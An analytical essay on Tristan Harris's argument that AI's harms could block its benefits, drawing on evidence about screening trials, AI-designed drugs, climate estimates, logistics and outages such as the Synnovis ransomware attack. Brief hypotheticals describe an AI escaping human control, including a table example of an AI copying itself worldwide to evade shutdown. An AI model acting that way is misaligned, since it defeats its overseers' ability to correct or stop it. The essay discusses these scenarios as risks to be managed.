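# How the harms of AI could prevent its benefits

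## The argument and its three premises

Technology companies and many researchers expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to bring new medicines, help fight climate change and make supply systems run better. Many of them also expect dangers, including engineered viruses and AI systems that nobody can control. The asymmetry argument holds that some of these harms could keep the benefits from ever reaching people, while the benefits would do nothing to stop those harms.

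In March 2026, Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google who now campaigns on AI, told Nate Hagens, host of the podcast The Great Simplification, that the downsides of AI can "undermine the upsides", but "the upsides can't prevent the downside". Suppose an AI cures cancer. That would not prevent a different AI from escaping human control and outdoing every military strategist, yet the uncontrolled AI could stop people from using the cure.

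About a minute earlier, Harris had called AI "a positive infinity of benefit and a negative infinity of risk". Taken literally, the phrase gives no guidance, because infinity minus infinity is undefined. He also conceded that neither he nor the people who want to go faster can predict what AI will discover. He uses the asymmetry to get around this problem, since a person doesn't need to know how large the harms or benefits are to see that the harms could cancel the benefits.

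### Harris and his earlier versions

Harris came to AI from social media. According to his official biography, the Center for Humane Technology's *Tristan Harris*, he made an internal presentation on distraction at Google in 2013, and the campaign that grew out of it led to the 2018 launch of the Center, a nonprofit he co-founded and leads as president. He told Hagens that people inside AI companies called him and his co-founder Aza Raskin in January 2023, shortly before OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, to warn of a large jump in what AI could do and an out-of-control race between companies. Harris and Raskin interviewed about a hundred people in the field, turned what they heard into a presentation called "The AI Dilemma", and moved the Center's work to AI.

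The argument was in print by that March, in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, an essay by Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) for *The New York Times*. They granted that AI might help to defeat cancer and solve the climate and energy crises, but wrote that the height of this "skyscraper of benefits" would not matter if its foundation collapsed. This foundation was largely language. They argued that democracy is a conversation that relies on language, and that AI had now mastered language well enough to manipulate people through it. They opened with a survey about human extinction, but the harm they described at length was the slow loss of a shared picture of reality. Mollman (2023), in *A.I. is ‘seizing the master key of civilization’*, a report for *Fortune*, pointed out that the three offered no specific ideas for regulation or legislation.

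Harris used the skyscraper image again at a United Nations event. Omoro's *Tristan Harris at the AI for Good Global Summit* reports him saying that AI could "undermine the foundation of society" on which the skyscraper depends. At the 2025 DLD conference in Munich, he replaced the skyscraper with a Jenga tower, in which players pull blocks out from below and stack them on top. DLD's *Why Tristan Harris Fears a “Race to Recklessness” in AI* gives his example of the trade, in which people gain new AI video and art but nobody knows what is true any more.

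The Jenga analogy is a stronger claim than the skyscraper analogy. In Jenga, each block added to the top is taken from lower in the tower, so every benefit reduces stability. That is plausible for synthetic video, where the same ability produces both art and forgeries. It is much less plausible for medicine, since a program can design antibiotics whether or not the world is full of fake recordings. The argument depends only on the weaker claim that some harms could bring the tower down.

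Harris (2025), in the April TED talk *The Narrow Path*, dealt more with likelihood than with asymmetry. He contrasted the "possible" of a technology, meaning the good it could do, with the "probable", meaning what its makers' incentives will lead to. He had drawn the same contrast for social media. For AI he saw two probable outcomes. If everyone gets powerful models, he expects chaos: more fraud, more hacking of critical infrastructure, and bad actors doing dangerous things with biology. If a few companies or states keep the models to themselves, he expects dystopia, with mass surveillance and unprecedented concentrations of wealth and power. The "narrow path" of the title is a course between these outcomes, in which anyone who holds power over AI is also responsible for it.

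His organisation's demands have become more specific since 2023. The Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Roadmap* has seven principles:

- independent oversight and rigorous safety testing
- a duty of care that makes companies answer for foreseeable harm
- design that supports human relationships instead of imitating them
- protection of meaningful work
- control by people over their own data and likeness
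- internationally agreed limits
- a public say in how companies and governments build and govern AI

The Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc*, its page for a 2026 documentary featuring Harris and Raskin, adds that the burden of proving safety falls on the builder. The principle on international limits applies the asymmetry to countries. Nations race for AI to strengthen their economies and armies, but AI beyond human control could destabilise both. In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), broadcast in October, Harris said that the race will change once people are more afraid of everyone losing than of losing to a rival.

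### The premises and the conclusion

Set out in steps, the argument has three premises.

1. AI's benefits need enabling conditions. These are whatever a benefit requires in order to reach people, such as working hospitals, electricity, trade, trust and the means to pay.
2. Some AI harms could destroy those conditions.
3. The benefits do not themselves prevent those harms.

The conclusion is that people cannot weigh AI's benefits against its harms as if the two were independent, and that they must deal with the gravest harms first.

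Tristan Harris gave his fullest illustration of the argument in April 2026 on Sam Harris's podcast *Making Sense* (transcript in Singju Post, 2026). He gave two examples, each pairing a benefit with a harm. Cancer drugs cannot stop a pathogen designed to wipe out humanity, but the pathogen would make the drugs irrelevant. And if AI raises economic growth to 10 or 15 per cent a year but also produces cyberweapons that can take down the financial system, those weapons threaten the money in which the growth is measured. The pathogen would kill the patients the drugs are meant to treat. The cyberweapons would destroy the system that brings people the benefits of growth, but the people would still be alive and might be able to rebuild it.

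The first part of the conclusion can be shown with arithmetic. Let *B* be the value of AI's benefits, *L* the value of the existing things a catastrophe would destroy, and *p* the probability of the catastrophe. Someone who treats the benefits and the catastrophe as independent computes *B* − *pL*. If the catastrophe also wipes out the benefits, the correct calculation is (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*, which is smaller by *pB*. If *B* is 100 and *L* is 200, a 1 per cent risk gives 98 by the first calculation and 97 by the second, a difference that would hardly change anyone's mind. At 50 per cent, the first gives 0 and the second gives −50. The correction is large only when the risk is large. It is also smaller if the benefits come early, because a cancer drug that works for twenty years before a catastrophe has already saved lives.

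The second part of the conclusion, that the gravest harms should be dealt with first, does not follow from the three premises. It also requires that acting first would lower the risk, and that the delay would do less harm than the risk it removes. Harris supports these assumptions with the marshmallow test, in which a child may eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. If people hold off and deal with the dangers, he says, they get the genuine benefits afterwards. The comparison makes waiting look better than it is, because the child who waits gets the reward, whereas some patients who wait for a delayed cure will die before it comes.

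Whether premise 3 holds depends heavily on which benefit one picks. A cancer drug does nothing to stop a hacker, but an AI that finds and repairs software faults can help stop one. Harris pairs each danger with a benefit that has no bearing on it, so the examples don't show what share of AI's benefits would protect against its dangers.

### Kinds of harm

"Harm" covers very different events, and the argument is stronger for some than for others. Of the five terms below, two describe how a harm comes about and three describe its size and speed, so a single event can fall under more than one.

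| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them | An AI copies itself to computers around the world when its operators try to shut it down, and they cannot find all the copies |
| Misuse | People deliberately use AI to cause harm | A terrorist group uses an AI model to make a virus more contagious |
| Catastrophic harm | Sudden damage on the scale of a severe pandemic or a collapse of essential services | A cyberattack cuts off electricity and payments across a country for weeks |
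| Corrosive harm | Gradual damage to trust, shared knowledge, livelihoods or political accountability | Forged recordings become so common that voters stop believing genuine ones |
| Existential catastrophe | Human extinction, or a loss of humanity's prospects from which there is no recovery | An engineered pathogen kills everyone |

The asymmetry is complete for an existential catastrophe, because nobody remains to receive the benefits or to try again. A catastrophe with survivors may only postpone the benefits, in which case its effect depends on how long recovery takes. A corrosive harm often reduces the benefits without preventing them entirely. People who no longer trust their health service, for example, can still use it, and some will still take the medicine.

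### Three claims that people confuse with it

The argument is that AI's benefits depend on avoiding its harms, and it does not require the harms to be larger than the benefits. A modest harm can block a much larger benefit, as a failed fuse can cut the power to a whole hospital. Harris told Time in 2023 that AI has "a lot of insane benefits" and that catastrophic risks are inseparable from them.

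The premises also don't make catastrophe likely. Premise 2 contains the word "could", so a person who puts the risk at one in a thousand can accept all three. Harris does think that serious harm is likely on the present course, but he bases this on a separate argument from his TED talk, that companies in a race have every incentive to cut corners on safety. Better incentives would weaken that argument but wouldn't change the asymmetry.

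Third, people confuse the argument with a demand to stop AI because of Harris's own record. In March 2023, as Time recounts, he and other well-known figures called on all AI laboratories to pause their work for six months, but none did. A pause is only one way to deal with the gravest harms first, however, and his organisation's seven principles include testing, liability and limits, but no general halt. Harris also distinguishes between kinds of AI. In a 2026 episode of his podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, he spoke of losing his mother to cancer and said that anyone in that position wants to speed up whatever might save a life. His guest, the physician Emilia Javorsky, argued for specialised tools that read scans or predict whether a drug is toxic, and against betting on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Harris agreed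 with her. Someone who accepts the asymmetry argument can therefore want more medical AI and want it sooner.

### The same question inside the industry

In July 2026, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI and Harvard, published the essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* on his blog, Windows on Theory. Speaking only for himself, he considers how AI's promised golden age might fail to arrive. He thinks things will more likely than not go well, but he lists five kinds of very bad outcomes: catastrophic misuse, loss of control, concentration of power in a few hands, a shift of world power towards authoritarian states, and a combination of smaller failures that he calls a "hot mess".

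He would not accept premise 3 in every case. In cybersecurity, he expects AI to eventually help defenders more than attackers, because cheap programming lets even a small hospital keep its software patched and its network monitored around the clock. Attackers may still have the advantage for a while if they adopt the tools sooner. He is less sure whether attackers or defenders will gain more when it comes to biological weapons. He sees AI models' refusals to answer dangerous questions as a way to gain time for other defences, such as early detection of viruses and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

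Barak also has doubts about a pause, though he wants to keep a verified one as an option. He thinks the best reason for a pause is that it would give safety research time to catch up. But inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, and if companies could keep selling existing models, they might compete even harder for customers until the pause ended. More generally, he worries that a measure against one danger can worsen another. Restricting powerful models to a few trusted parties makes misuse harder but also helps concentrate power, which is close to Harris's choice between chaos and dystopia.

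Barak guesses that if AI turns out badly, it will be through the hot mess. In his scenario, people blame AI for heavy job losses and turn against it. Data centre construction slows, computing power runs short, and companies reserve what they have for their richest clients. Then terrorists use AI in an attack that is serious but well short of catastrophic. The US government panics and bars new models from general use, so the best systems serve only national security and the AI labs' own research. China starts a secret programme, and eventually one side, believing that it has a temporary lead, is tempted to strike first. Elsewhere in the essay, he describes a world that keeps AI out of healthcare and self-driving cars while rushing it into autonomous weapons.

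In that story the public loses the best AI well before any catastrophe, because a government tries to deal with a grave danger first. In Harris's cancer example, the harm prevents the benefit directly, by destroying what the benefit needs. A much smaller harm is enough in Barak's sketch, because frightened people respond to it by cutting off the benefit themselves.

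## The medical, climate and logistical benefits and what they depend on

Few people would dispute premise 1, that AI's benefits need enabling conditions, but the benefits differ in how many conditions they need and for how long. Software that helps a doctor read a scan needs a working clinic on the day of the scan, while a new drug needs volunteers, hospitals and regulators to keep working for years before ordinary patients can take it. The strength of the evidence also varies. Researchers have tested some uses of AI on tens of thousands of people, but the largest promised benefits are still forecasts.

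### Breast screening

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, both tested in randomised trials. The largest screening trial was in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it.

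*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported that screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without it. False alarms did not increase, as 98.5 per cent of the women without cancer in both groups got a correct all-clear.

The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, the ones that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 cancers against 93. This 12 per cent reduction could easily be due to chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. The researchers showed what they had set out to show, that AI was not worse by 20 per cent or more, but not that it reduces interval cancers.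 They did not measure deaths, so the number of lives saved is unknown.

When AI software marks an area on a mammogram, the woman benefits only if a radiologist agrees that it looks suspicious, the clinic calls her back, a laboratory examines a tissue sample, and she gets surgery or drugs if the sample is cancerous. Sweden already had all of this, as well as a public programme that invites women for screening. In places without such a programme, the software has no mammograms to read.

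AI made the programme less dependent on breast radiologists, who are in short supply. Lund University noted the shortage when it announced the results, and *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the same shortage in screening programmes generally, with the workload set to grow as guidelines extend screening to younger and older women. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that AI reduced radiologists' reading work in the Swedish trial by 44 per cent. So although AI's benefits depend on certain conditions, AI can also make some conditions less necessary. A screening service that lost a third of its radiologists might cope with AI but fail without it, provided its computers still worked.

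### How far AI-designed drugs have come

The evidence for AI-designed drugs is much thinner. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved none as of October 2026, according to *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), a review by the consultancy IntuitionLabs.

Drugs go through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 checks safety and dosage in a small group, often of healthy people. Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works in patients, and phase 3 is the larger comparison that regulators usually base approval on. *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets* (Haque and Sai-Palm, 2026), a conference paper, surveyed the drugs that AI had helped to develop. According to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), it counted 117 drugs from 63 companies, of which 60 had completed phase 1 and only 8 had completed phase 2. The count includes both drugs that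 AI designed from scratch and drugs for which it sped up a single step.

*Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that close to 90 per cent of AI-discovered molecules get through phase 1 trials, compared with 40 to 65 per cent of drugs historically. In phase 2 the rate is about 40 per cent, the same as for other drugs. If both rates hold, about 36 per cent of AI-discovered molecules would pass both phases, compared with 16 to 26 per cent of other drugs. However, the phase 1 advantage is disputed. The review cites Bender and colleagues, who object that most of the AI-derived drugs act on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

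Some of the failures are well known. In 2020, DSP-1181 became the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, but its developers dropped it two years later. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment, BEN-2293, was safe but did not relieve itching or inflammation. Schrödinger, which designs drugs by computer simulation, stopped a trial in 2025 after the treatment killed two patients.

The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that the FDA should decide in mid-March 2027. In a head-to-head trial, the pill completely cleared the skin of 35 per cent of patients after 16 weeks, against 14 per cent for Sotyktu, an approved rival. Its inventors relied on physics-based simulation and targeted a protein that other researchers had already shown to matter in psoriasis,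 though newspapers have called the pill AI-designed. Whether 2027 brings the first approved AI drug may therefore depend on what counts as AI.

### One drug's path to patients

Rentosertib fits the label better because its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Half of patients die within roughly two to four years of diagnosis.

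Insilico picked the protein, called TNIK, at the end of 2019. The discovery paper, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, reports that going from the target to a candidate ready for safety testing took roughly 18 months. By the company's own estimate, this stage usually takes two and a half to four years, so AI saved between one and two and a half years.

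Human testing began with 78 healthy volunteers. Then 71 patients at 22 sites in China took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air after a full breath than at the start, while those on placebo lost 20.3 millilitres. But the trial mainly tested safety, and each of its four groups had fewer than twenty people. The lung result was a reason to run a bigger trial, but it could not settle whether the drug works.

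That bigger trial will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks each, and its first patient took the drug on 9 September 2026. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, reports that the company expects to enrol the last patient by November 2028, have first results in December 2029, apply for approval by March 2030 and receive it in September 2030. Of the 48 months from first dose to approval, 26 are for finding patients, 12 for treating the last of them, and 10 for analysis, paperwork and the regulator's review. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said that once a candidate exists "you're moving with the speed of traffic". If everything goes to plan, the drug will reach the market almost eleven years after the AI chose its target.

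Volunteers are the scarcest resource on this schedule. A patient with a fatal lung disease has to agree to a year of tests and a chance of getting the placebo, and trust what doctors say about the risks. OncoDaily's *A Unified Framework for Pre-Screening and Screening Tools in Oncology Clinical Trials* (2026) reports that 3 to 5 per cent of eligible cancer patients join a trial, and that enrolment in company-run cancer trials took six months longer in 2023 than in 2019. AI may help by searching health records for suitable patients, one of the uses that *AI-based augmentation of oncology clinical trials* (Villa, Eadie and colleagues, 2026) reviews. This still depends on hospitals keeping good records and patients agreeing to take part.

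The trial also needs about 50 hospitals to keep measuring lung function in the same way until 2029. The researchers could lose months of data to a ransomware attack or an epidemic that filled the wards. All of the sites are in China, so how soon patients elsewhere could get the drug depends partly on whether their regulators trust evidence from Chinese trials. In 2022 the FDA declined to approve sintilimab, a cancer drug that had worked in a Chinese trial, and asked for a trial in several countries.

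An approved drug still has to be manufactured. Cisplatin, a cheap chemotherapy drug sold in the US since 1978, ran short nationwide in 2023. An Indian factory that made about half of the US supply had halted production after inspectors found serious quality problems there. Doctors had to ration the drug even though they knew how to use it.

Someone also has to pay for a drug. Nintedanib, an existing drug for the same lung disease, won European approval in 2015. But the body that decides what England's health service will fund limited it until 2023 to patients who had already lost a good deal of lung capacity. Even a funded drug may spread slowly. Sotyktu went on sale in 2022 with hopes of becoming a blockbuster, usually a drug with sales of a billion dollars a year, but pharmaphorum puts its 2025 sales at $291 million. Patients must also be willing to take what their doctors prescribe, and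 people's refusal of vaccines shows that some may not be.

AI has shortened one of about a dozen stages in rentosertib's development. The other stages take as long as they would have if a chemist had designed the molecule.

### A century of biology in a decade

The most influential forecast of AI's medical benefits is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amodei predicted that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years of being developed. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a large population of AI systems that do nearly everything biologists do, including planning experiments and directing robots or people to run them.

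Amodei estimates that biology has about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. A small number of researchers make most of them, and many could have come sooner. For example, scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Amodei infers that talent is scarce and that AI could multiply the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold. He doesn't predict a hundredfold increase because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and because experiments take time.

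He also lists what would slow progress. Cells grow at their own pace, and studies on people can last years. Good data is scarce, living systems are so complex that it is hard to change one part predictably, and human institutions add delay, for example through the bureaucracy around trials. The laws of physics set a final limit. He expects AI to find ways around most of these over time, for example through laboratory models that better predict what a drug will do in people.

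Amodei argues that much of the delay in clinical trials comes from testing drugs that barely work, since detecting a small effect takes a huge study. Drugs that work very well can move faster. For example, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months. He thinks about a year from start to finish is possible for such drugs.

The geneticist Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), objects that he confuses how likely a trial is to succeed with how long it takes. Her example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Experiments on rats predict unusually well which osteoporosis drugs will work in people, and 84 per cent of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 58 per cent across all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs are in late-stage development, which suggests that better candidates alone are not enough to attract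 companies. To show that a drug prevents fractures, a company has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion.

Amodei is right that excellent drugs need far smaller trials. Suppose that 6 per cent of untreated patients break a bone within three years. By the standard formula for trial size, researchers need about 3,700 patients to show that a drug works if it prevents a third of those fractures, but only about 250 if it prevents all of them. But they still have to wait for fractures to happen in the untreated group. Safety testing also requires a minimum number of patients, however well the drug works. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one person in a thousand, researchers have to give the drug to about 3,000 people. Enrolment can also be slow even for a small trial. The rentosertib trial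 needs 26 months to enrol 320 patients.

Teslo thinks the delays could shrink, but mainly through changes that people have to make. Regulators could accept early signs of benefit, such as higher bone density, instead of waiting for evidence of fewer fractures, though it took 12 years to get bone density qualified as a measure. Other countries could copy Australia, where most early trials can start once an ethics committee agrees, without separate approval from the regulator. People in the industry told her that this lets trial sites start about twice as fast as in the United States.

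The most important feature of Amodei's forecast for the asymmetry argument is its starting assumption that "everything goes right". Every obstacle he lists slows science in a society that otherwise works. He adds that new medicines generally reach patients once developed, which is a fair description of rich countries in peacetime. He does not claim that this would hold after a catastrophe, and he calls AI's risks "the only thing standing between us" and a very good future. He and Harris agree that the benefits depend on enabling conditions.

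### Climate: emissions saved and electricity used

There are estimates of how much AI could reduce the world's emissions if people used it widely, but nobody has measured how much it has reduced them so far.

*Energy and AI* (International Energy Agency, 2025) estimated that wide use of existing AI applications could cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 1.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, or around 5 per cent of emissions from energy. The savings would come, for example, from better-controlled factories and buildings and more efficient transport. The estimate excludes scientific breakthroughs and assumes that businesses adopt these tools at scale, which the agency warned nothing currently ensures. It wrote that the overall effect could be marginal without data, digital infrastructure, skilled staff and suitable rules.

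According to the same report, data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, some 1.5 per cent of the world's total, and the agency's central projection for 2030 was about 945. For 2035 its projections ranged from roughly 700 to 1,700, depending on how fast AI spreads and how efficient the equipment becomes. Emissions from this electricity would rise from about 180 million tonnes a year to 300 million by 2035 in the central case, and to 500 million in the highest one. These figures include data centres not used for AI.

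In theory, AI could prevent three to five times as many emissions as data centres produce. But data centres emit as soon as their computers run, while the savings depend on millions of separate decisions by the owners of factories, buildings and vehicles.

In *Green and intelligent*, Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) estimated a much larger saving, of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035. They looked at only three sectors and assumed that AI would help low-carbon technologies improve and spread faster. Electricity generation accounts for 1.8 billion tonnes of the saving, cars and other light vehicles for 0.5 to 0.6 billion, and meat and dairy for 0.9 to 3.0 billion, which is the source of almost all the uncertainty. The upper figure requires very many people to switch to alternative proteins, and although AI can make these cheaper and tastier, people may still not choose them. The researchers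 put AI's own emissions at 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes, well above the energy agency's figures for all data centres, and still found a net saving. They also argued that markets would not deliver this saving unless governments took an active role.

Predicting wind power can help lower emissions, but only if the electricity market and the grid can use the predictions. In 2019 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind reported that a model predicting wind farms' output 36 hours ahead had raised the value of their electricity by about 20 per cent, compared with making no delivery commitments in advance. The prediction lets the owner promise power for a particular hour. Emissions fall only if the grid operator relies on that promise and tells a gas or coal plant to produce less. The market also has to reward the promise, and the power lines need room for the electricity. In advanced economies a new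 transmission line takes four to eight years to build, according to the International Energy Agency, and permits account for much of that time.

New materials must pass through more steps before they bring benefits. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), Merchant and colleagues at DeepMind used AI to predict 380,000 stable crystals that might be useful in batteries or solar cells. Before one of them could cut emissions, it would have to work in a laboratory and then in a product, a factory would have to get the ingredients to make it, and customers would have to choose it over what they use now. Policy affects each step, and it can also encourage uses of AI that raise emissions. Oil and gas companies adopted AI early to find and extract fuel more cheaply, and where emitting carbon is free, they have good reason to continue.

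### Logistics

Companies have measured gains in logistics for years, though often from older mathematical methods that people would not now call AI. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) describes software that plans the daily rounds of about 55,000 drivers for the American parcel company UPS. It saves roughly $300 to $400 million and 100 million miles a year, or about seven miles per driver each working day. In 2025 Amazon said that a new AI model for directing its warehouse robots would cut their travel time by 10 per cent.

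Demand forecasting has been tested more openly. *M5 accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2022) describes a contest to predict sales of thousands of products at ten Walmart shops. The winning entry, which used machine learning, was about 22 per cent more accurate than the best standard statistical method. Better forecasts mean fewer empty shelves and less spoiled food. The International Energy Agency estimated that using AI to locate faults on electricity grids can shorten power cuts by 30 to 50 per cent.

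These are improvements to systems that already work. The UPS software needs open roads, fuel, accurate maps and a connection to the driver. The Walmart data came from 2011 to 2016, a period without a major disruption, and a model trained on what people buy in normal years has little data for predicting what they will buy when they start to hoard. Since late 2023, attacks on ships in the Red Sea have sent much of the traffic between Asia and Europe around Africa. The detour adds about ten days, and software can plan it well but cannot reopen the shorter route.

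Insecure software can also remove the gains directly. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware knocked out the computers of Maersk, then the world's largest container shipping company, which had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that staff had worked by hand for ten days and that volume had fallen by only 20 per cent. Trade survived the loss of software reasonably well, but optimisation was among the first things lost, so AI's contribution to trade may be more fragile than trade itself. A company that replaces experienced planners with AI would also have fewer people who know how to do the work by hand.

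### What would survive in a badly damaged society

Knowledge is the most durable benefit. If AI finds a new antibiotic and the recipe is public, the recipe survives a financial collapse, and people who still have chemists and a factory can make the drug later. Equipment also lasts for a while. A solar panel that AI helped design keeps producing power for decades, and a model that runs on a hospital's own computer can keep reading scans without the internet as long as the hospital has electricity and spare parts.

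Benefits that need many institutions to work at once would disappear much sooner. Screening is vulnerable because it is easy to postpone. In March 2020 the United Kingdom paused breast screening because of COVID-19, and the charity Breast Cancer Now estimated that nearly a million women missed their mammograms, even though hospitals, money and the power supply were still working. Drug trials that last for years would stop, and so would the effort to fit a century of progress in biology into a decade, which depends on laboratories, trials and enormous data centres at the same time. Fine adjustments to delivery routes and stock levels would also end early, but people would hardly notice among the larger losses.

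Companies developed and tested the mRNA vaccines faster than any earlier vaccine, even though a pandemic was killing millions of people. Governments paid in advance, volunteers came forward and regulators gave the trials priority. The institutions that make medicines kept working and had a strong reason to hurry. A less deadly event could do more damage to this benefit if it disabled hospitals' computers or turned volunteers away from trials. Premise 1 therefore holds for all of the benefits below, but how much a given harm would reduce a benefit depends on which of that benefit's conditions it breaks.

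| Benefit | State of the evidence | Main enabling conditions |
|---|---|---|
| AI-supported breast screening | Shown in a large randomised trial to catch more cancers with no more false alarms; effect on deaths unknown | A screening programme, radiologists, electricity, secure computers, capacity to treat the cancers it finds |
| AI-designed drugs | In phase 3 trials; no FDA approval as of October 2026 | Volunteers, trial hospitals, regulators, factories, payers, trust in doctors |
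| A century of biology in 5 to 10 years | Forecast by Amodei | All of the above, plus data centres, laboratories and faster trials |
| Lower emissions from existing AI tools | Modelled at 1.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 | Wide adoption by industry, digital infrastructure, grid capacity, climate policy |
| Lower emissions from faster spread of clean technology | Modelled at 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 in three sectors | Active government, investment, permits, changes in what people buy and eat |
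| New low-carbon materials | Computer predictions; large-scale use is a hope | Laboratories, mines, factories, trade, customers |
| Better routes and warehouses | Measured or announced by the companies themselves | Open roads and sea lanes, fuel, working networks, secure software |
| Better demand forecasts | Measured on past sales | Reliable data and buying habits that resemble the past |

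## Disasters that stop short of extinction

Premise 2 is that some AI harms could destroy the conditions its benefits depend on. This is easiest to test on disasters that most people survive, because many are on record. Hospitals have lost their computers, countries have lost their electricity, and a pandemic has interrupted medicine almost everywhere. AI caused none of these events, but they show how much is lost in a sudden failure and how long recovery takes.

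### How one failure stops many benefits

Medicine, energy and logistics all depend on the same few systems: electricity, data networks, payments, hospitals and shipping. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds around midday. Trains stopped, phones lost signal, many shops could not take cards, and hospitals ran on generators and put off routine work. Engineers restored almost all of the power by the next morning. A rise in voltage caused the blackout by disconnecting one power plant after another, and investigators found no sign of a cyberattack.

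Services that share a system can all fail at once, even if each is as reliable as it would be on a separate system. Suppose that ten hospital services each depend on a computer system that fails one day in a hundred. If the ten systems are separate, the services will practically never all fail on the same day, and those still running can take on some of the work of the others. If all ten use one system, each still fails one day in a hundred, so the average loss of service is the same, but they all fail together and none can take on the others' work.

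Hospitals contain many such links that few people notice until they break. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a review of cases from around the world, describes a ransomware attack on the hospital in Dax, France. (In a ransomware attack, criminals lock computers and demand payment.) Staff there could no longer confirm from digital records that surgical instruments were sterile, so they cancelled operations. In other attacks, staff lost the use of networked blood fridges, pagers and electronic doors.

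Stopping a cyberattack can also spread the disruption. When criminals got into the Irish health service's network in May 2021, the service switched off all of its computer systems to contain the damage, Loretta O'Grady recounts in *Oral and Poster Abstracts of the 13th ISNS European Regional Meeting*. Her laboratory in Dublin, which screens newborn babies for rare diseases, lost its systems because they were on the same national network.

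The same applies to machinery. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) reports a speech by Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). He listed electricity switching, dams, factory lines and refrigeration among the physical processes that now depend on software. Attackers had hit the refrigeration systems of French supermarkets the month before.

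### Synnovis, CrowdStrike and COVID-19

Synnovis tests blood and other samples for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. Two hospital trusts own it with a private company, SYNLAB, according to NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident*. On 3 June 2024, a ransomware attack hit nearly all of its computer systems. Over the next sixteen weeks, the two trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024). Services were close to normal by then, but Synnovis was still restoring its blood transfusion systems.

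The damage extended to the blood supply outside London. Without its computers, Synnovis could not match blood to patients as quickly as usual, so hospitals relied more on O negative, which nearly anyone can receive. BTW Media reports that the affected hospitals used 94 per cent more of it, which contributed to a national shortage when donations were already under pressure.

*NHS Cyberattack in UK Inflicted Long-Term Harm on Patient Health* (Claims Journal, 2025) cites NHS data that list two cases of major harm from the attack, 11 of moderate harm and more than 120 of minor harm. Major harm meant lasting damage to a patient's health or a shorter life. King's College Hospital later confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack. In *Patient death linked to cyber attack on NHS pathology provider* (Digital Health News, 2025), the hospital said its investigation had found "a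 number of contributing factors", including a long wait for a blood test result. The attack therefore contributed to the death, but the patient might have died without it.

Six weeks after the attack on Synnovis, on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1 per cent of the world's total. Airlines cancelled more than 5,000 flights that day. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* found disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals with available data, or 34 per cent. Of the disrupted services, 58.1 per cent were back within six hours and 7.8 per cent were out for more than 48 hours. The researchers checked whether hospital systems responded over the internet, which let them count outages but not injured patients.

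Outages caused by deliberate attacks tend to last much longer. When an attack forces a hospital to work without its usual systems, the disruption lasts more than 24 days on average, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*. CrowdStrike knew what it had broken and published a fix within hours, but after an attack, engineers have to find out what the intruders changed before they can safely reconnect anything.

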